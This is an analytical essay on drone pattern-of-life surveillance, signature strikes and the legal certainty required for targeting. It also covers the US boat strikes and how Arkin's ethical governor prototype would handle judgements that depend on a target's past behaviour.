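# Pattern-of-life analysis and the use of past behaviour in automated targeting decisions

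## What pattern-of-life analysis is and how it feeds a decision to strike

Pattern-of-life analysis is the practice of inferring who people are, or what a place is used for, from behaviour observed over hours, days or weeks. Military forces use it to choose whom or what to attack, and to judge when an attack would kill bystanders. In a hypothetical case, a single frame of drone video shows four men loading long crates into a white van outside a house. The frame could show a family moving out, a trader restocking or an armed group collecting rockets. Analysts who had already watched the house for a week might have seen the van make the same daily round of market stalls, or they might have seen it stop on two nights beside a stretch of road where bombs went off the next morning. Most people would judge the men differently in these two cases, even though the frame is the same. Such a judgement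 is history-dependent, meaning that its correct answer can differ between two identical present situations because their pasts differ.

This matters for automated weapons because engineers have proposed placing an automatic check between a system's choice to attack and the attack itself. The check is a program that tests the proposed attack against coded legal and mission rules, then permits or blocks it. The best-known design, the roboticist Ronald Arkin's ethical governor, evaluates a description of the situation that it rebuilds on every cycle. A check that uses only current facts must give the same answer in both versions of the van case. If the attack would be lawful in one version and unlawful in the other, the check will get one of them wrong, however good its rules are. The check can still take account of the past if an analyst or another program has already reduced the week's observations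 to a label such as "hostile", but it then relies on that earlier judgement and repeats any mistake in it.

### How the practice grew after 2001

Police have long watched suspects' houses. Pattern-of-life analysis applied this method to a new kind of enemy, using new aircraft. *Employing ISR* (intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance) by Flynn, Juergens and Cantrell (2008), which draws on the experience of US special operations task forces in Iraq and Afghanistan between 2004 and 2007, describes this enemy as "low-contrast". Unlike a warship or an airfield, an insurgent in a city doesn't stand out from his surroundings, so observers have to pick him out by what he does and whom he meets. Drones made this kind of watching practical because they can stay over a place for longer than crewed aircraft and put no pilot at risk. *Rethinking the Drone War* (Lewis and Vavrichek, 2016) lists pattern-of-life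 analysis among the capabilities that this endurance brought.

For Flynn and his co-authors, perhaps the most famous example was the killing of Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, the leader of al-Qaeda in Iraq, in June 2006, after more than 600 hours of surveillance of his network. Aircraft needed help from human sources to find him. According to a commentary in The Washington Times (2006), an informant in Jordanian custody pointed US forces to Zarqawi's spiritual adviser, and they then monitored the adviser's mobile phone. Michigan Public's *Attack on Zarqawi Followed Weeks of Waiting* (2006) reported that Zarqawi's own people had led coalition and Iraqi forces to the safehouse near Baquba. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Zarqawi air strike shows aerial flexibility, general says*, the pilot learned only the next day who the target had been. The pilot acted on a conclusion that analysts and commanders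 had drawn from the target's history, much as an automatic check would act on a label.

The volume of surveillance rose quickly. A Predator squadron of about 20 aircraft flew more than 2,250 hours over Iraq in May 2006, according to *Predator Unit Puts Eyes Over Iraq* (2006), a story from DVIDS, the US military's news service. Two years later, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that Predator patrols had doubled in a year and that the force was supplying ground troops with more than 13,400 hours of video a month, equivalent to roughly eighteen cameras running day and night. Analysis lagged behind collection. U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Commander's Handbook for Persistent Surveillance* (2011) described troops as "starving" for usable information "while drowning in data". The handbook proposed defining persistent surveillance as watching a priority target constantly, or for long enough and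 often enough that a commander can act in time. Pattern-of-life analysis is the inference that people draw from the resulting footage.

### From a baseline to a decision

Pattern-of-life analysis starts with a baseline, a picture of what is normal for a place. The Department of the Army's *Advanced Situational Awareness* (2021), a training circular for soldiers on the ground, explains the logic in its simplest form. Baselines change with the day of the week, the hour and the weather, so the observer keeps updating them. An anomaly is a departure from the baseline in either direction, such as a crowd in a street that usually has little foot traffic, or no cars on a road that is usually jammed. The observer makes a decision by comparing the anomaly with the baseline.

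The first step, establishing a baseline, is hard. The Army circular says that soldiers should do this in the first fifteen minutes of observation, although fifteen minutes cannot show how activity varies from day to day. It also recommends building the baseline while the enemy is absent, but recognising that absence requires some of the knowledge that the analysis is meant to supply. Drone crews can watch for far longer. Flynn and colleagues describe the "Unblinking Eye", a round-the-clock watch on a known or suspected site or person, with three aircraft orbits as the usual best practice once a target is close.

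Next, analysts link people, vehicles and places. They note every place and person a suspect visits and treat each as a possible node in his network, with its own visitors to follow. Tracking cars from the air was central to this work and among its hardest tasks. Over many hours, video analysts learned to recognise a man by his gait, dress, companions and parking habits. *Employing ISR* reports these as high-confidence indicators but does not test how often such recognition was wrong.

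Later proposals called for software to do more of the linking. *Activity-Based Intelligence*, an article on US military analysis, recommends that every record carry a place and a time from when it is collected. It also recommends that analysts keep old records accessible, because later events may give meaning to an observation that seemed irrelevant at the time, and nobody can know in advance which observations will matter.

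Every source has gaps. Video can track a person without revealing who he is. The Christian Science Monitor's *A long trail to finding Zarqawi* recounts that in June 2004, two years before the Baquba strike, US officials thought Zarqawi might have been at the door of a building when it blew up. Aerial footage showed the blast throwing a man backwards and colleagues hurrying him into a convoy, but the officials could never establish that he was Zarqawi. The early Predator camera also covered a patch of ground only about 100 metres across, so it missed events one street away. An intercepted phone signal can locate a handset but may not show who is holding it. Informants can report what someone intends but often cannot say exactly where he is, and they may be acting for money or revenge. Flynn and colleagues therefore wanted the sources to corroborate one another, with informants and intercepts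 used to decide where the aircraft should start looking.

Analysts use these pieces to form a hypothesis, for instance that the house is a bomb workshop and the van its delivery vehicle, and then wait for events that would support or contradict it. In the task forces, video specialists and operators rewound the recording to check whether a "trigger event" had happened, while colleagues kept watching the live feed. The commander could then order a raid, call an airstrike, bring in another sensor or continue watching. Capture was normally preferred because prisoners could provide information. Under the Army circular's "rule of threes", one anomaly seldom justifies a decision, but three or more usually do. A single act, such as an insurgent reloading his weapon, can still be enough, and the rule never overrides the rules of engagement, the orders that govern when troops may use force.

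Flynn and colleagues, who were arguing for a larger surveillance fleet, credit these methods with hundreds of successful raids but give no count of raids on the wrong house. Their account is good evidence that patient watching can find people who hide well, but it does not show how often the methods lead to mistakes.

### Deciding who is a fighter, and finding civilians

One use of pattern-of-life analysis is to classify people and objects. The legal scholars Blank and Guiora sort people who take part in hostilities by how often and how regularly they do so, which a single image could not show. Classifying a building can also require observation over time, because a school can lose its protection if an armed group uses it to store weapons. Signature strikes, which target people of unknown identity whose behaviour or characteristics match a set pattern, depend most heavily on this kind of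 classification.

Pattern-of-life analysis is also used to find out when civilians are present. The Joint Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an instruction that the US military has since replaced, set out how to estimate harm to civilians before a strike. Its method did not account for passing pedestrians and cars that planners could not foresee. It therefore told staff to use pattern-of-life analysis to find gatherings of civilians and, where possible, to plan the strike around them. It also limited the age of the imagery used for an estimate to 90 days, or 180 with a waiver if intelligence showed no sign of change.

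The two uses depend on past observations to different degrees. Analysts can use a live camera to check a forecast that a courtyard will be empty at noon, but not a belief about what a man did last week. The difference is smaller when people are indoors. A family inside a house can't be seen from above, so an observer knows they are there only from having seen them enter and not come out.

### How certain the attacker must be

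The Joint Staff's *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology (CDM)* (2009), a set of briefing slides, defined positive identification as "reasonable certainty" that the object of attack is a legitimate target under the law of war and the applicable rules of engagement. Staff had to answer five questions before a strike, and the first was whether they had positive identification. The others were whether civilians or protected objects lay within the weapon's reach, whether a different weapon or method would spare them, how many people the attack would probably hurt, and whether that harm was excessive relative to the expected military gain. Staff calculated the casualty figure from the area affected, the estimated density of people there by day or night, and a multiplier for the weapon. According to the slides, this was not an exact science, and pattern of life "assists".

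"Near certainty" is a stricter standard than "reasonable certainty", and US policy applied it to civilian harm. In a 2013 speech quoted by Lewis and Vavrichek, President Obama required "near-certainty that no civilians will be killed or injured" before any strike in the counterterrorism campaign. The lower standard stayed in use elsewhere. According to Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike*, the rules for the US drone strike in Kabul in August 2021 reportedly required only reasonable certainty about the target and about the absence of civilians.

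Neither phrase specifies a percentage. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, argue that the usual picture of a single fixed threshold of certainty does not match how forces actually choose targets. *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* (international humanitarian law) argues that reaching the required certainty reasonably takes a fair evaluation of the sources, data and methods behind an assessment. This is awkward for anyone writing rules for an automatic check, because a program needs a definite test and "reasonable certainty" describes the quality of a human assessment. IHL does have a default, which Lewis and Vavrichek restate, that a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian.

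### Why a matching pattern can mislead

How sure an analyst should be depends partly on a number that no video shows. The base rate is the share of a population that belongs to the category sought, before any evidence about an individual. Imagine a town with 10,000 adult men, 50 of them fighters, so that the base rate is 0.5 per cent. Suppose that a certain habit of driving at night appears in 90 per cent of fighters and in only 2 per cent of other men. The habit then picks out 45 fighters and 199 civilians. About 18 per cent of the men who match are fighters, and the rest are false positives, people wrongly placed in the category sought. Bayes' rule gives the general relation, with F for "is a fighter" and M for "matches the pattern":

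P(F | M) = P(M | F) × P(F) / [P(M | F) × P(F) + P(M | not F) × P(not F)]

A second sign with the same rates raises the figure to about 91 per cent if it occurs independently of the first among fighters and among civilians. If the second sign only accompanies the first, the figure stays near 18 per cent, however many such signs the analyst collects. A taxi driver who works at night, for example, also stops often at strangers' houses. The Army's rule of threes counts anomalies but does not require them to be independent.

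A good tip raises the base rate. If one in four of the men who visit a house named by an informant is a fighter, a visitor with the same driving habit has about a 94 per cent chance of being one. This is a strong argument for using other intelligence to direct the aircraft. It is also a reason for caution about following links outward from the tip, because the base rate may fall with each step. An analyst in the field has to estimate all of these rates, and learning how often civilians show the same suspicious behaviour means watching many people of no military interest.

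Confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes, distorts the estimate of how likely a man is to be a fighter. An event that is equally common among fighters and civilians should not change that estimate, but an observer who already suspects the man tends to count it against him. Long surveillance captures many of these events, such as someone handing over a bag or a car taking a detour. The observer can therefore grow more confident over a week of footage that contains no real information about who the man is.

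## Signature strikes and the legal judgements that depend on past conduct

A personality strike is an attack on a known, named individual. The attacker already has a reason to kill him and uses surveillance to find him and confirm his identity, as in the 2006 strike on Zarqawi. A signature strike has no named target, so the observed pattern of behaviour must also provide the reason for the attack. This adds a source of error, because civilians can show the same pattern. Analysts may be right about what people did and still mistake civilians for legitimate targets.

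Signature strikes probably made up most of the US drone campaign in Pakistan. In *New Article on the Legality of Signature Strikes*, a post on the law blog Opinio Juris, the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller cites a Reuters report that only 8 per cent of the 500 "militants" killed by drones between 2008 and 2010 were leaders or organisers. Heller infers that the United States could have known only those men's identities in advance. Rank is a rough guide to whose identities were known, since an agency may also know the names of some junior fighters.

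### From Pakistan in 2008 to the guidance of 2013

The CIA began using signature strikes in Pakistan's tribal areas in 2008, under President George W. Bush. President Obama continued the practice there, and in April 2012 he authorised the CIA and the military's Joint Special Operations Command to use it in Yemen, according to Geographical Imaginations' *Targeted killings and signature strikes* (2012). By then, a sustained pattern of life that an observer found suspicious often triggered a strike, without any sudden threat. One anonymous official repeated a joke that the CIA would see three men doing jumping jacks and suspect a terrorist training camp. The government kept its list of signatures secret.

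On 17 March 2011 a US drone strike hit an open-air meeting in Datta Khel, a town in North Waziristan, and killed about 40 people. Stanford Law School and NYU School of Law's *Living Under Drones* (2012), which draws on more than 130 interviews, identifies the gathering as a meeting of tribal elders. They had come to settle a dispute over a chromite mine and had told the local military post about it ten days earlier. Four men from a local Taliban group were reportedly there because the elders needed them to reach a settlement. An unnamed US official maintained that the dead were heavily armed and had behaved as militants linked to al-Qaeda would. Reprieve, a charity that campaigns against the strikes, proposed the research for the report, and its Pakistani partner helped to find witnesses, but Pakistan's army chief also described the dead as peaceful citizens.

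From the air, a meeting of elders looks much like a meeting of militant commanders. Men arrive in vehicles, some with rifles, and sit talking for hours. The presence of a few known militants would strengthen the suspicion that the men were commanders. The mine dispute and the notice to the army suggested otherwise, but both came before the meeting, and more video would probably have revealed neither. Someone would have had to ask the Pakistani authorities or know how the district settles disputes.

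A strike in Yemen on 29 August 2012 killed an imam named Salem, who had preached against al-Qaeda the Friday before. Three young men had come to his village and demanded to speak to him. He agreed to meet them in the open outside the mosque and took a younger relative, a policeman, for protection. A drone killed all five within minutes. E-International Relations' *Death by Data* treats this as a probable signature strike, though the United States has never explained it to the family. An observer who knew only that three suspects had met two other men could easily have counted those two as associates, while one who knew about the sermon might have seen that the imam was in danger from his visitors.

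In May 2013 Obama signed the Presidential Policy Guidance. According to the Center for American Progress (2016), it governed lethal force outside "areas of active hostilities", so it presumably did not apply to Afghanistan. The New York Times took it to mean that the CIA and the military would stop attacking unidentified people in countries like Pakistan on mere suspicion. Officials were less clear, and Common Dreams (2013) quoted a senior official who said that people present at the facilities of al-Qaeda and associated forces were still subject to lethal action, which makes presence at a certain kind of place a signature.

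The guidance stayed classified for three years, while the public had a three-page fact sheet. In a later report on its legal and policy framework, the White House presented such rules as going beyond what the law of armed conflict requires. That made them easy to undo, since a president can withdraw a policy that the law does not require. President Trump reportedly brought signature strikes back within months of taking office in 2017.

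### The boats struck since September 2025

US forces have since used a similar approach at sea. Since 2 September 2025 they have attacked boats in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific that the government accuses of smuggling drugs. The attacks have killed at least 246 people, according to an Associated Press count given in Inquisitr's *US military kills 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat* (2026). After a strike on 30 November 2026, Southern Command, the US headquarters for most of Latin America, said the boat had been on an established trafficking route and that "confirmed intelligence" showed it was involved in trafficking. The command did not name the dead, identify a criminal group or say what the boat was carrying, according to The Rio Times' *US Strike Kills Six on Caribbean Boat* (2026).

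Most accounts of what officials have said about identification come from lawmakers who attended closed briefings. After one on 30 October 2025, Representative Sara Jacobs, a Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, said Pentagon officials had told her that they did not need to positively identify the people on a vessel before striking it. *Democrats Condemn Trump Administration for Secrecy on Boat Strikes* (Barnes, Jimison and Mineiro, 2025) reports her saying that officials did have to show a connection to a designated terrorist organisation, even one "as much as three hops away from a known member". At a November briefing, officials told lawmakers that US forces often did not know who was aboard, according to Latin Times, which cites CNN. Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said at the same briefing that the campaign relied on intelligence linking the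 vessels to drugs. Seven government officials told The Intercept (2025) that the military had admitted in classified briefings that it did not know exactly whom it was killing. The accounts agree, but outsiders cannot check the wording.

If each person in a network adds 30 new contacts, almost 28,000 people are within three hops of a single member, and the base rate of traffickers among them could be very low. Intelligence about a particular boat would raise that rate, but the public cannot judge how good the intelligence is. Jacobs also said that the government could not hold or try one survivor, partly because it "could not satisfy the evidentiary burden".

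Forever Wars' *Three Hops To Your Doom* equates the rule on identification with the CIA's rule for signature strikes in Pakistan. The comparison is fair as far as identity goes, but at sea the pattern mainly describes the boat's route and suspected cargo. The people are hit because they are aboard, so a man hired for one trip is treated the same as a senior trafficker.

The legal basis for the strikes is also disputed. The administration claims to be in an armed conflict with drug cartels, while Just Security's *U.S. Boat Strike Campaign* denies that such a conflict exists in law. Ben Saul, the UN special rapporteur on human rights and counterterrorism, wrote in September 2026 that the strikes "plausibly constitute crimes against humanity". The Pentagon's watchdog plans to examine whether commanders followed the established targeting process, but will not assess whether the strikes were legal,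 according to The Korea Times' *US military says 5 killed by strike on alleged drug boat* (2026).

The first boat strike also led to a case in which past conduct mattered very little. The strike killed nine people and left two men clinging to the wreckage, and a second strike killed them. The White House defended the second strike as self-defence, meant to ensure that the boat was destroyed. Two people familiar with the matter told the Associated Press that the Pentagon knew there were survivors (Mascaro, *Pentagon knew boat attack left survivors but still launched follow-up strike*). Some legal scholars say that killing them would have been illegal whether or not there was an armed conflict. The men's condition could be seen without a week of footage, so an automatic check that used only current information could have blocked the second strike, given a rule against attacking shipwrecked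 people and an accurate description of the scene.

### Heller's test of the signatures

Heller (2013) wrote *'One Hell of a Killing Machine'* when, by his account, scholars had paid almost no attention to the legality of signature strikes. Under his test, as described in a report of his lecture on the article (UCLA International Institute, 2013), a strike is lawful only if (1) the signature, if true of a person, would make that person a lawful target, and (2) the attacker had enough evidence that it was true. Heller applied this test to several of the at least fourteen signatures that the United States had used.

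He accepted two, with conditions. An attacker may target unknown people who are transporting weapons, but being armed isn't enough, since nearly all men in Yemen are. An attacker may also strike a known al-Qaeda compound, but if people use it mainly for civilian purposes, it is a lawful target only while someone is using it for military ones.

Heller considered the evidence behind three signatures plainly inadequate: being a man of military age in an area of known terrorist activity, consorting with known militants, and travelling in a truck with other armed men through territory under al-Qaeda's control. He called the category of military-age males a remnant of the Vietnam War. Civilians can match these signatures, as when a shopkeeper serves known militants or armed men in Yemen share a truck to a wedding.

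"Facilitating terrorist activity" fell in between, because it covers very different conduct. Heller would allow attacks on people who guide an armed group, gather military intelligence in enemy territory or supply ammunition during fighting. He would not allow attacks on people who recruit, raise money, spread propaganda or give fighters food and lodging. A drone crew watching a man carry sacks into a fighters' camp therefore has to know whether the sacks contain ammunition or food.

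Heller also pointed out that some signatures need a long record to confirm them. To establish that someone belongs to an armed group, analysts have to track him over time and draw on intercepted communications and human sources. Signature strikes mostly hit low- and mid-level militants, who seldom attract that kind of investigation. The most controversial strikes took place in parts of Pakistan and Yemen where intercepts and informants were scarce, so analysts there were especially unlikely to have the record these signatures required.

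All of this assumes an armed conflict. Outside one, human rights law governs killing by the state, and Heller concluded that it would forbid most of the signature strikes that the law of war permits. Resolving the dispute over whether a conflict exists could therefore decide whether the boat strikes are lawful, without any need to examine the signatures.

Heller expected progressives to object because he found some signature strikes lawful, and conservatives to object because he found many unlawful. One reader of his blog questioned his view that a single accidental civilian death makes an attack unlawful under human rights law, since a police officer can also kill a bystander through an honest mistake. Another wanted him to say which of the treaty rules in his argument the United States accepts as binding.

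Judging the signatures one at a time is also a problem because analysts may combine several, which strengthens the evidence if the signs are independent. Heller could not assess such combinations because the government disclosed neither the signatures nor the evidence behind particular strikes. His classification is most secure for signs that would still describe ordinary residents however many similar signs were added.

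### What the Red Cross guidance asks about the past

Heller's categories depend on what it means to belong to an armed group and to take a direct part in fighting, and the treaties define neither. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) tried to define both in *Direct Participation in Hostilities* (2009). The text followed five meetings, each of 40 to 50 legal experts, who often disagreed. It presents the ICRC's own views and does not bind governments.

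The treaties forbid deliberate attacks on civilians but suspend this protection "for such time as" they directly participate in the fighting. The ICRC takes participation to mean specific acts, each of which must meet all three of its conditions. The act must be likely to harm a party's military operations or capacity, or to cause death, injury or destruction to protected people or objects. The harm must follow directly from the act, or from a coordinated operation of which the act is an integral part. The purpose of the act must be to support one party to the conflict to the detriment of another.

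Participation begins with preparation for a particular operation and includes the journey there and back. It ends once the person has separated from the operation, for instance by hiding his weapon and returning to other activities. He then regains his protection until he takes part again. Lawyers call this the "revolving door". The ICRC defends it by arguing that even repeated participation by an individual civilian doesn't reliably predict what he will do next.

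People whose continuing role is to fight for an organised armed group have what the ICRC calls a "continuous combat function". They cease to be civilians, and the other side may attack them for as long as they keep the role, including between battles. Otherwise, the ICRC argues, members of such groups could fight by night and be protected as farmers by day, while government soldiers could be attacked at any time. The role requires lasting integration into the group. It can start before a recruit's first attack if the group has trained and equipped him to fight. It excludes financiers, recruiters, propagandists and people who only smuggle or make weapons.

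An observer may recognise the role at a glance from a uniform or certain weapons. Otherwise, the ICRC allows "conclusive behaviour" as evidence, such as repeated participation that points to a standing function. A member who took part in three ambushes is a lawful target even on his day off, while a villager whom fighters forced to join the same three is protected between them. The number of ambushes therefore cannot distinguish the two men, and an overhead camera is poorly suited to showing who gives a man orders.

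Preparation is similarly hard to judge. Loading bombs onto an aircraft for an attack on military objectives counts as direct participation, even if the aircraft leaves the next day, but moving bombs from a factory towards a storehouse for unspecified later use doesn't. Men loading rockets into a van could be doing either. This casts some doubt on Heller's approval of strikes on people transporting weapons. Under the guidance, a smuggler adding to a general stock remains a civilian, although the weapons may be a lawful target.

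Critics have faulted the guidance both for protecting too many people and for protecting too few. Krebsbach (2017), in *Totality of the Circumstances*, contrasts it with the US Defense Department's Law of War Manual, which rejects the revolving door and withholds protection between acts from people who repeatedly take a direct part in hostilities. In a related ruling in 2006, Israel's High Court held that a civilian who has made a terrorist organisation his "home" and commits a chain of hostile acts loses his immunity for the whole chain, because his rests between acts are preparation for the next one. Philip Alston, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, objected in 2010 that the idea of a continuous function turns "for such time" into all the time and risks the killing of someone who has already quit.

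The disagreement is about how long a past act should count against a person. Anyone coding rules for an automatic check would have to pick an answer, and that choice could decide whether a man who has taken part in three ambushes is killed.

### When the past is unknown

Under Article 50(1) of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a person whose status is in doubt is presumed to be a civilian. The ICRC extends this presumption to doubt about whether a civilian is taking a direct part in hostilities. The attacker must take all feasible precautions to find out, and if doubt remains, the person is protected. A program can easily apply this default by blocking the attack whenever the person's history is missing. When only part of the history is known, someone has to decide how much certainty an attack requires, and Heller found no international standard for that.

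The United States has not ratified the protocol. The Defense Department's manual at first denied that customary law contained such a presumption, but a 2023 revision told commanders to presume that people are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

An earlier US practice did the opposite. Heller's 2012 Opinio Juris post *Signature Strikes* quotes a New York Times report that the Obama administration in effect counted all military-age males in a strike zone as combatants unless explicit intelligence proved them innocent after their deaths. One reader urged caution because the report relied on unnamed officials describing a document that outsiders had not seen. Heller replied that critics could take the officials at their word until the government disavowed them. Another reader distinguished between counting the dead and the legal advice that commanders receive before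 a strike. That distinction is sound, but the count still matters for later strikes, because an agency that records every dead man of fighting age as a combatant will find few of the errors in its signatures.

### Six ways a judgement can depend on the past

These rules depend on the past in several ways, and a surveillance record would have to preserve something different for each. The table gives a legal example of each, with an invented scene that two different histories could have led to.

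| What matters about the past | Legal example | One scene, two histories |
|---|---|---|
| A single event | An attacker may not target a fighter who has surrendered, unless he then commits a hostile act or tries to escape. | A man stands beside a rifle on the ground. He has just surrendered, or he has put it down to drink. |
| Repetition | Repeated participation on behalf of an armed group can show a continuous combat function. | A man mends his roof. He joined one ambush last year, or a dozen as part of a group. |
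| Duration | A continuous combat function requires lasting integration into the group. | A man sleeps at home. He has served in a group's fighting unit for a year, or he helped it for one afternoon. |
| Order | A hostile act after surrender ends the protection that surrender gave. | A man kneels beside a rifle. He fired and then surrendered, or he surrendered and then fired. |
| Absence over a period | A member who has left the group and returned to civilian life regains protection. | A man ploughs a field. He has had no part in the group for a year, or he fought for it last week and remains a member. |
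| Change of use | A mainly civilian compound is a lawful target only while someone uses it for military purposes. | A compound stands with its gates shut. Fighters still keep weapons inside, or they moved them out yesterday. |

Past conduct matters in two different ways in these examples. A surrender changes the law that applies to a man, and observing him afterwards, however closely, can't replace knowing that he surrendered. The compound's history is only evidence of whether weapons are there now, which an informant inside could establish without knowing anything about last week. Membership of an armed group lies somewhere between these cases. A captured roster might prove it, but someone would have to check that the man hadn't left since the group drew it up.

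Absence is the hardest thing to establish by surveillance. One clear sighting can show that a man took part in an ambush, but analysts need nearly unbroken coverage, or a source who knows him well, to show that he has stayed away from the group for a year. If a camera loses him every evening, analysts can't tell from the footage what he does at night.

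## What an ethical governor reads before it permits or blocks an attack

A program that checks attacks against rules about surrender, group membership or the use of a building relies on another part of the system to supply the facts. Ronald Arkin, Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan finished a prototype of such a program, the ethical governor, at the Georgia Institute of Technology in 2009. It is named after James Watt's governor, which kept a steam engine running within safe limits. According to the 2018 survey *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, researchers generally credit the ethical governor as the first implementation of ethical machine reasoning. A later version, built for healthcare, monitors how people with Parkinson's disease and their caregivers interact.

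The US Army Research Office funded the original ethical governor. In his final report to that office, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment*, Arkin (2009) described the aim as robots that might act more humanely than people do under great stress. His team demonstrated the governor on a simulated drone in MissionLab, his laboratory's own software for planning and simulating robot missions.

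### The inputs and the blackboard

The governor sits between the controller, which proposes actions, and the machinery that would carry them out. When the controller proposes a lethal action, the governor either permits or blocks it. If it blocks the action, the drone resumes its mission, and the governor reports which rule caused the block so that the planning software or a human commander can look for another course of action.

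The governor receives a proposed action from the controller. From the perception system, it gets a class for each detected object, such as combatant or noncombatant, and a certainty, λ. It gets its rules from two databases and outside intelligence from the Global Information Grid, the US military's information-sharing network. Before the mission, planners set a threshold, τ, for each class. A target counts as "discriminated", meaning sufficiently identified, only if λ reaches τ.

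The evidence generator turns these data into logical assertions, for example that the target is discriminated, that it is inside a designated kill zone or that it is close to a medical facility. It posts them on the evidence blackboard, a store from which the rule-testing part of the governor takes its facts. The assertions describe the current state of the robot and of any potential target. Each time the controller submits an action, the governor recomputes the whole blackboard and tests the rules again, so an assertion from the previous cycle remains only if the generator produces it again from the new data.

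The design does have a "long-term memory" and a "short-term memory", but both names are misleading for anyone interested in past behaviour, because the two memories are the databases of rules. The long-term memory holds rules taken from the laws of war, and the design requires a special two-key permission to change them. The short-term memory holds the rules of engagement for the current mission. Each entry records whether the rule is a prohibition or an obligation, where it comes from, whether it is active and what its logical form is. The rule that protects cultural property has this form:

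TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark

If both assertions are true, the rule forbids the attack. Neither memory holds a record of what any person did.

### The order of the tests

The governor starts testing only if the drone is authorised to use lethal force, there is a military necessity, and a human has assumed responsibility. It then works through the following steps.

1. It checks whether the target is sufficiently discriminated.
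2. It evaluates every active prohibition. If even one comes out true, it blocks the attack.
3. It evaluates the active obligations, such as a mission rule that the drone must engage enemy convoys. If none comes out true, it blocks the attack.
4. It searches for a weapon and a release position that would keep harm to civilians and buildings acceptable. If it finds none, it blocks the attack.

Writing F for a prohibition, O for an obligation and R for the existence of an acceptable weapon and release position, the condition for an attack is:

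permit = (λ ≥ τ) ∧ ¬(F₁ ∨ … ∨ Fₘ) ∧ (O₁ ∨ … ∨ Oₙ) ∧ R

The third step makes the governor stricter than the law, since it blocks lawful attacks that no mission rule demands. The second step has a weakness, because a prohibition takes effect only when its conditions evaluate to true. If a man has surrendered but the evidence generator produces no assertion that he has, a rule against attacking people who have surrendered won't protect him unless the programmers have made missing information a reason to stop.

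The fourth step applies the philosopher Michael Walzer's principle of double intention, under which an attacker must not intend civilian deaths and must also try to reduce them. The program starts with the most effective weapon and tries each release position that would destroy the target. It discards positions that violate a prohibition, estimates the casualties and structural damage at the others and keeps the least harmful. It then compares that harm with the importance of the target on a scale from 1 to 5. If the harm is too great, the program moves to a less effective weapon and repeats the search. The prototype allows no collateral damage at level 1, a low amount at level 2, a medium amount at levels 3 and 4 and a high amount at level 5. These values and the weapon statistics were hypothetical.

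### The funeral and the convoy

Arkin's team described two demonstrations in detail. In both, the drone flew a "hunter-killer" mission over two kill zones, with permission to engage groups of enemy soldiers, small convoys and tanks. The team set the controller to propose an attack on every enemy target it identified, so that the governor would have attacks to block.

In one demonstration, the drone finds enemy soldiers attending a funeral in a cemetery. The evidence generator posts four relevant assertions: that the target is within the kill zone, is discriminated, is near a cultural landmark and is a muster, the military word for an assembly of troops. The governor retrieves its active rules and finds that the prohibition on attacking near cultural landmarks applies, because the system counts the cemetery as one. It suppresses the attack and reports why.

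The result is humane, but it does not depend on who the mourners are. The governor receives the finding that they are enemy troops as an input. Had the same group still been walking to the cemetery along an open road, the landmark rule might not have applied, and the decision would have depended on that finding. Where fighters wear no uniform, an observer would need to know who the men were, or what they had done before, to tell a militia funeral from a village one. The meeting of elders at Datta Khel in 2011 was not beside a cemetery, so a governor that received the label "enemy muster" for it would have permitted the strike if the mission rules required attacks on musters and the damage estimate was acceptable.

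In the other demonstration, an enemy convoy stands with a hospital to its west, a crowded apartment building to its north and a stationary taxi to its south. No prohibition forbids attacking the convoy, and an obligation to engage enemy convoys applies. The search begins with a guided bomb. The team had assigned it a 90 per cent chance of destroying a small convoy and a radius of 2,000 feet within which it could kill civilians. The governor rejects release positions that would damage the hospital and selects one that spares both buildings but may kill the people in the taxi. In the same data, the Hellfire missile had a civilian damage radius of only 20 feet, but a 20 per cent chance of success. The program stops at the first weapon whose harm is acceptable, so it minimises the bomb's casualties without comparing them with the missile's.

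The prototype also bases its casualty estimate on where people and buildings are now as it searches over weapons and positions. An observer who had watched the street for several days might know that the taxi usually leaves after a few minutes, or that children cross at noon, which could be a reason to wait.

### How the past could get in

One line of the algorithm refers to an earlier event. If a "previously identified target" has surrendered or been wounded, the program is supposed to change that person's status to noncombatant and notify friendly forces to take him prisoner.

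The line applies only after a prohibition has denied permission to attack. The governor then holds fire. If the man has surrendered, it calls for his capture, and if some other prohibition was responsible, it reports and replans. The reference to the past therefore changes what happens after a block, which must itself come from the rules and the current assertions.

When a person's status changes, the system also has to store the new status and recognise the same person later. Suppose a man surrenders, the camera turns away for ten minutes, and the drone then finds him crouching beside a rifle. If the system has kept his noncombatant label and the perception system attaches it to the right man, the governor can protect him. Otherwise he looks like an armed enemy. The label is a memory variable, a stored value that carries a fact about the past into the current state. Someone also has to decide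 when to delete it, since a man who surrenders and then opens fire loses his protection. The algorithm can grant noncombatant status but has no step for withdrawing it.

Past behaviour could influence the governor more through the intelligence feed. Analysts who had watched a house for a week could send their conclusion over the network, and the governor would use it to revise λ, its certainty about the target. The design did not specify the method for doing this, though Arkin's team expected it to be probabilistic. The choice of method would matter a great deal because the analysts might have drawn their conclusion from the same drone's video. In that case, a program that treated the video and the conclusion as independent evidence would raise λ without any new evidence.

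Maps and rules can also reflect conclusions about the past. Someone has to mark kill zones, hospitals and cultural landmarks before the mission, and operators can switch individual rules on or off. If an armed group has left a building and a clinic has moved in, the governor can protect the clinic only after someone updates the map or a sensor detects the change.

Arkin's project produced one component that responds to earlier events. Arkin reported a prototype "ethical adaptor", which used a computational model of guilt to change the robot's behaviour if it acted unethically. Because the guilt concerned the robot's own conduct, the adaptor could make a drone more cautious after a mistake but could not help establish a target's past behaviour.

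### The assumption that the labels are right

The designers stated that their research assumed a system could discriminate targets accurately, with measures of uncertainty, despite the confusion of battle. They believed engineers would eventually achieve this, and built the governor to act on the information once it existed. This is a reasonable way to divide the engineering work, because one team can develop the governor before another has finished the sensors. However, the demonstrations tested how the program applied rules to correct descriptions, and could not show how often the descriptions would be wrong.

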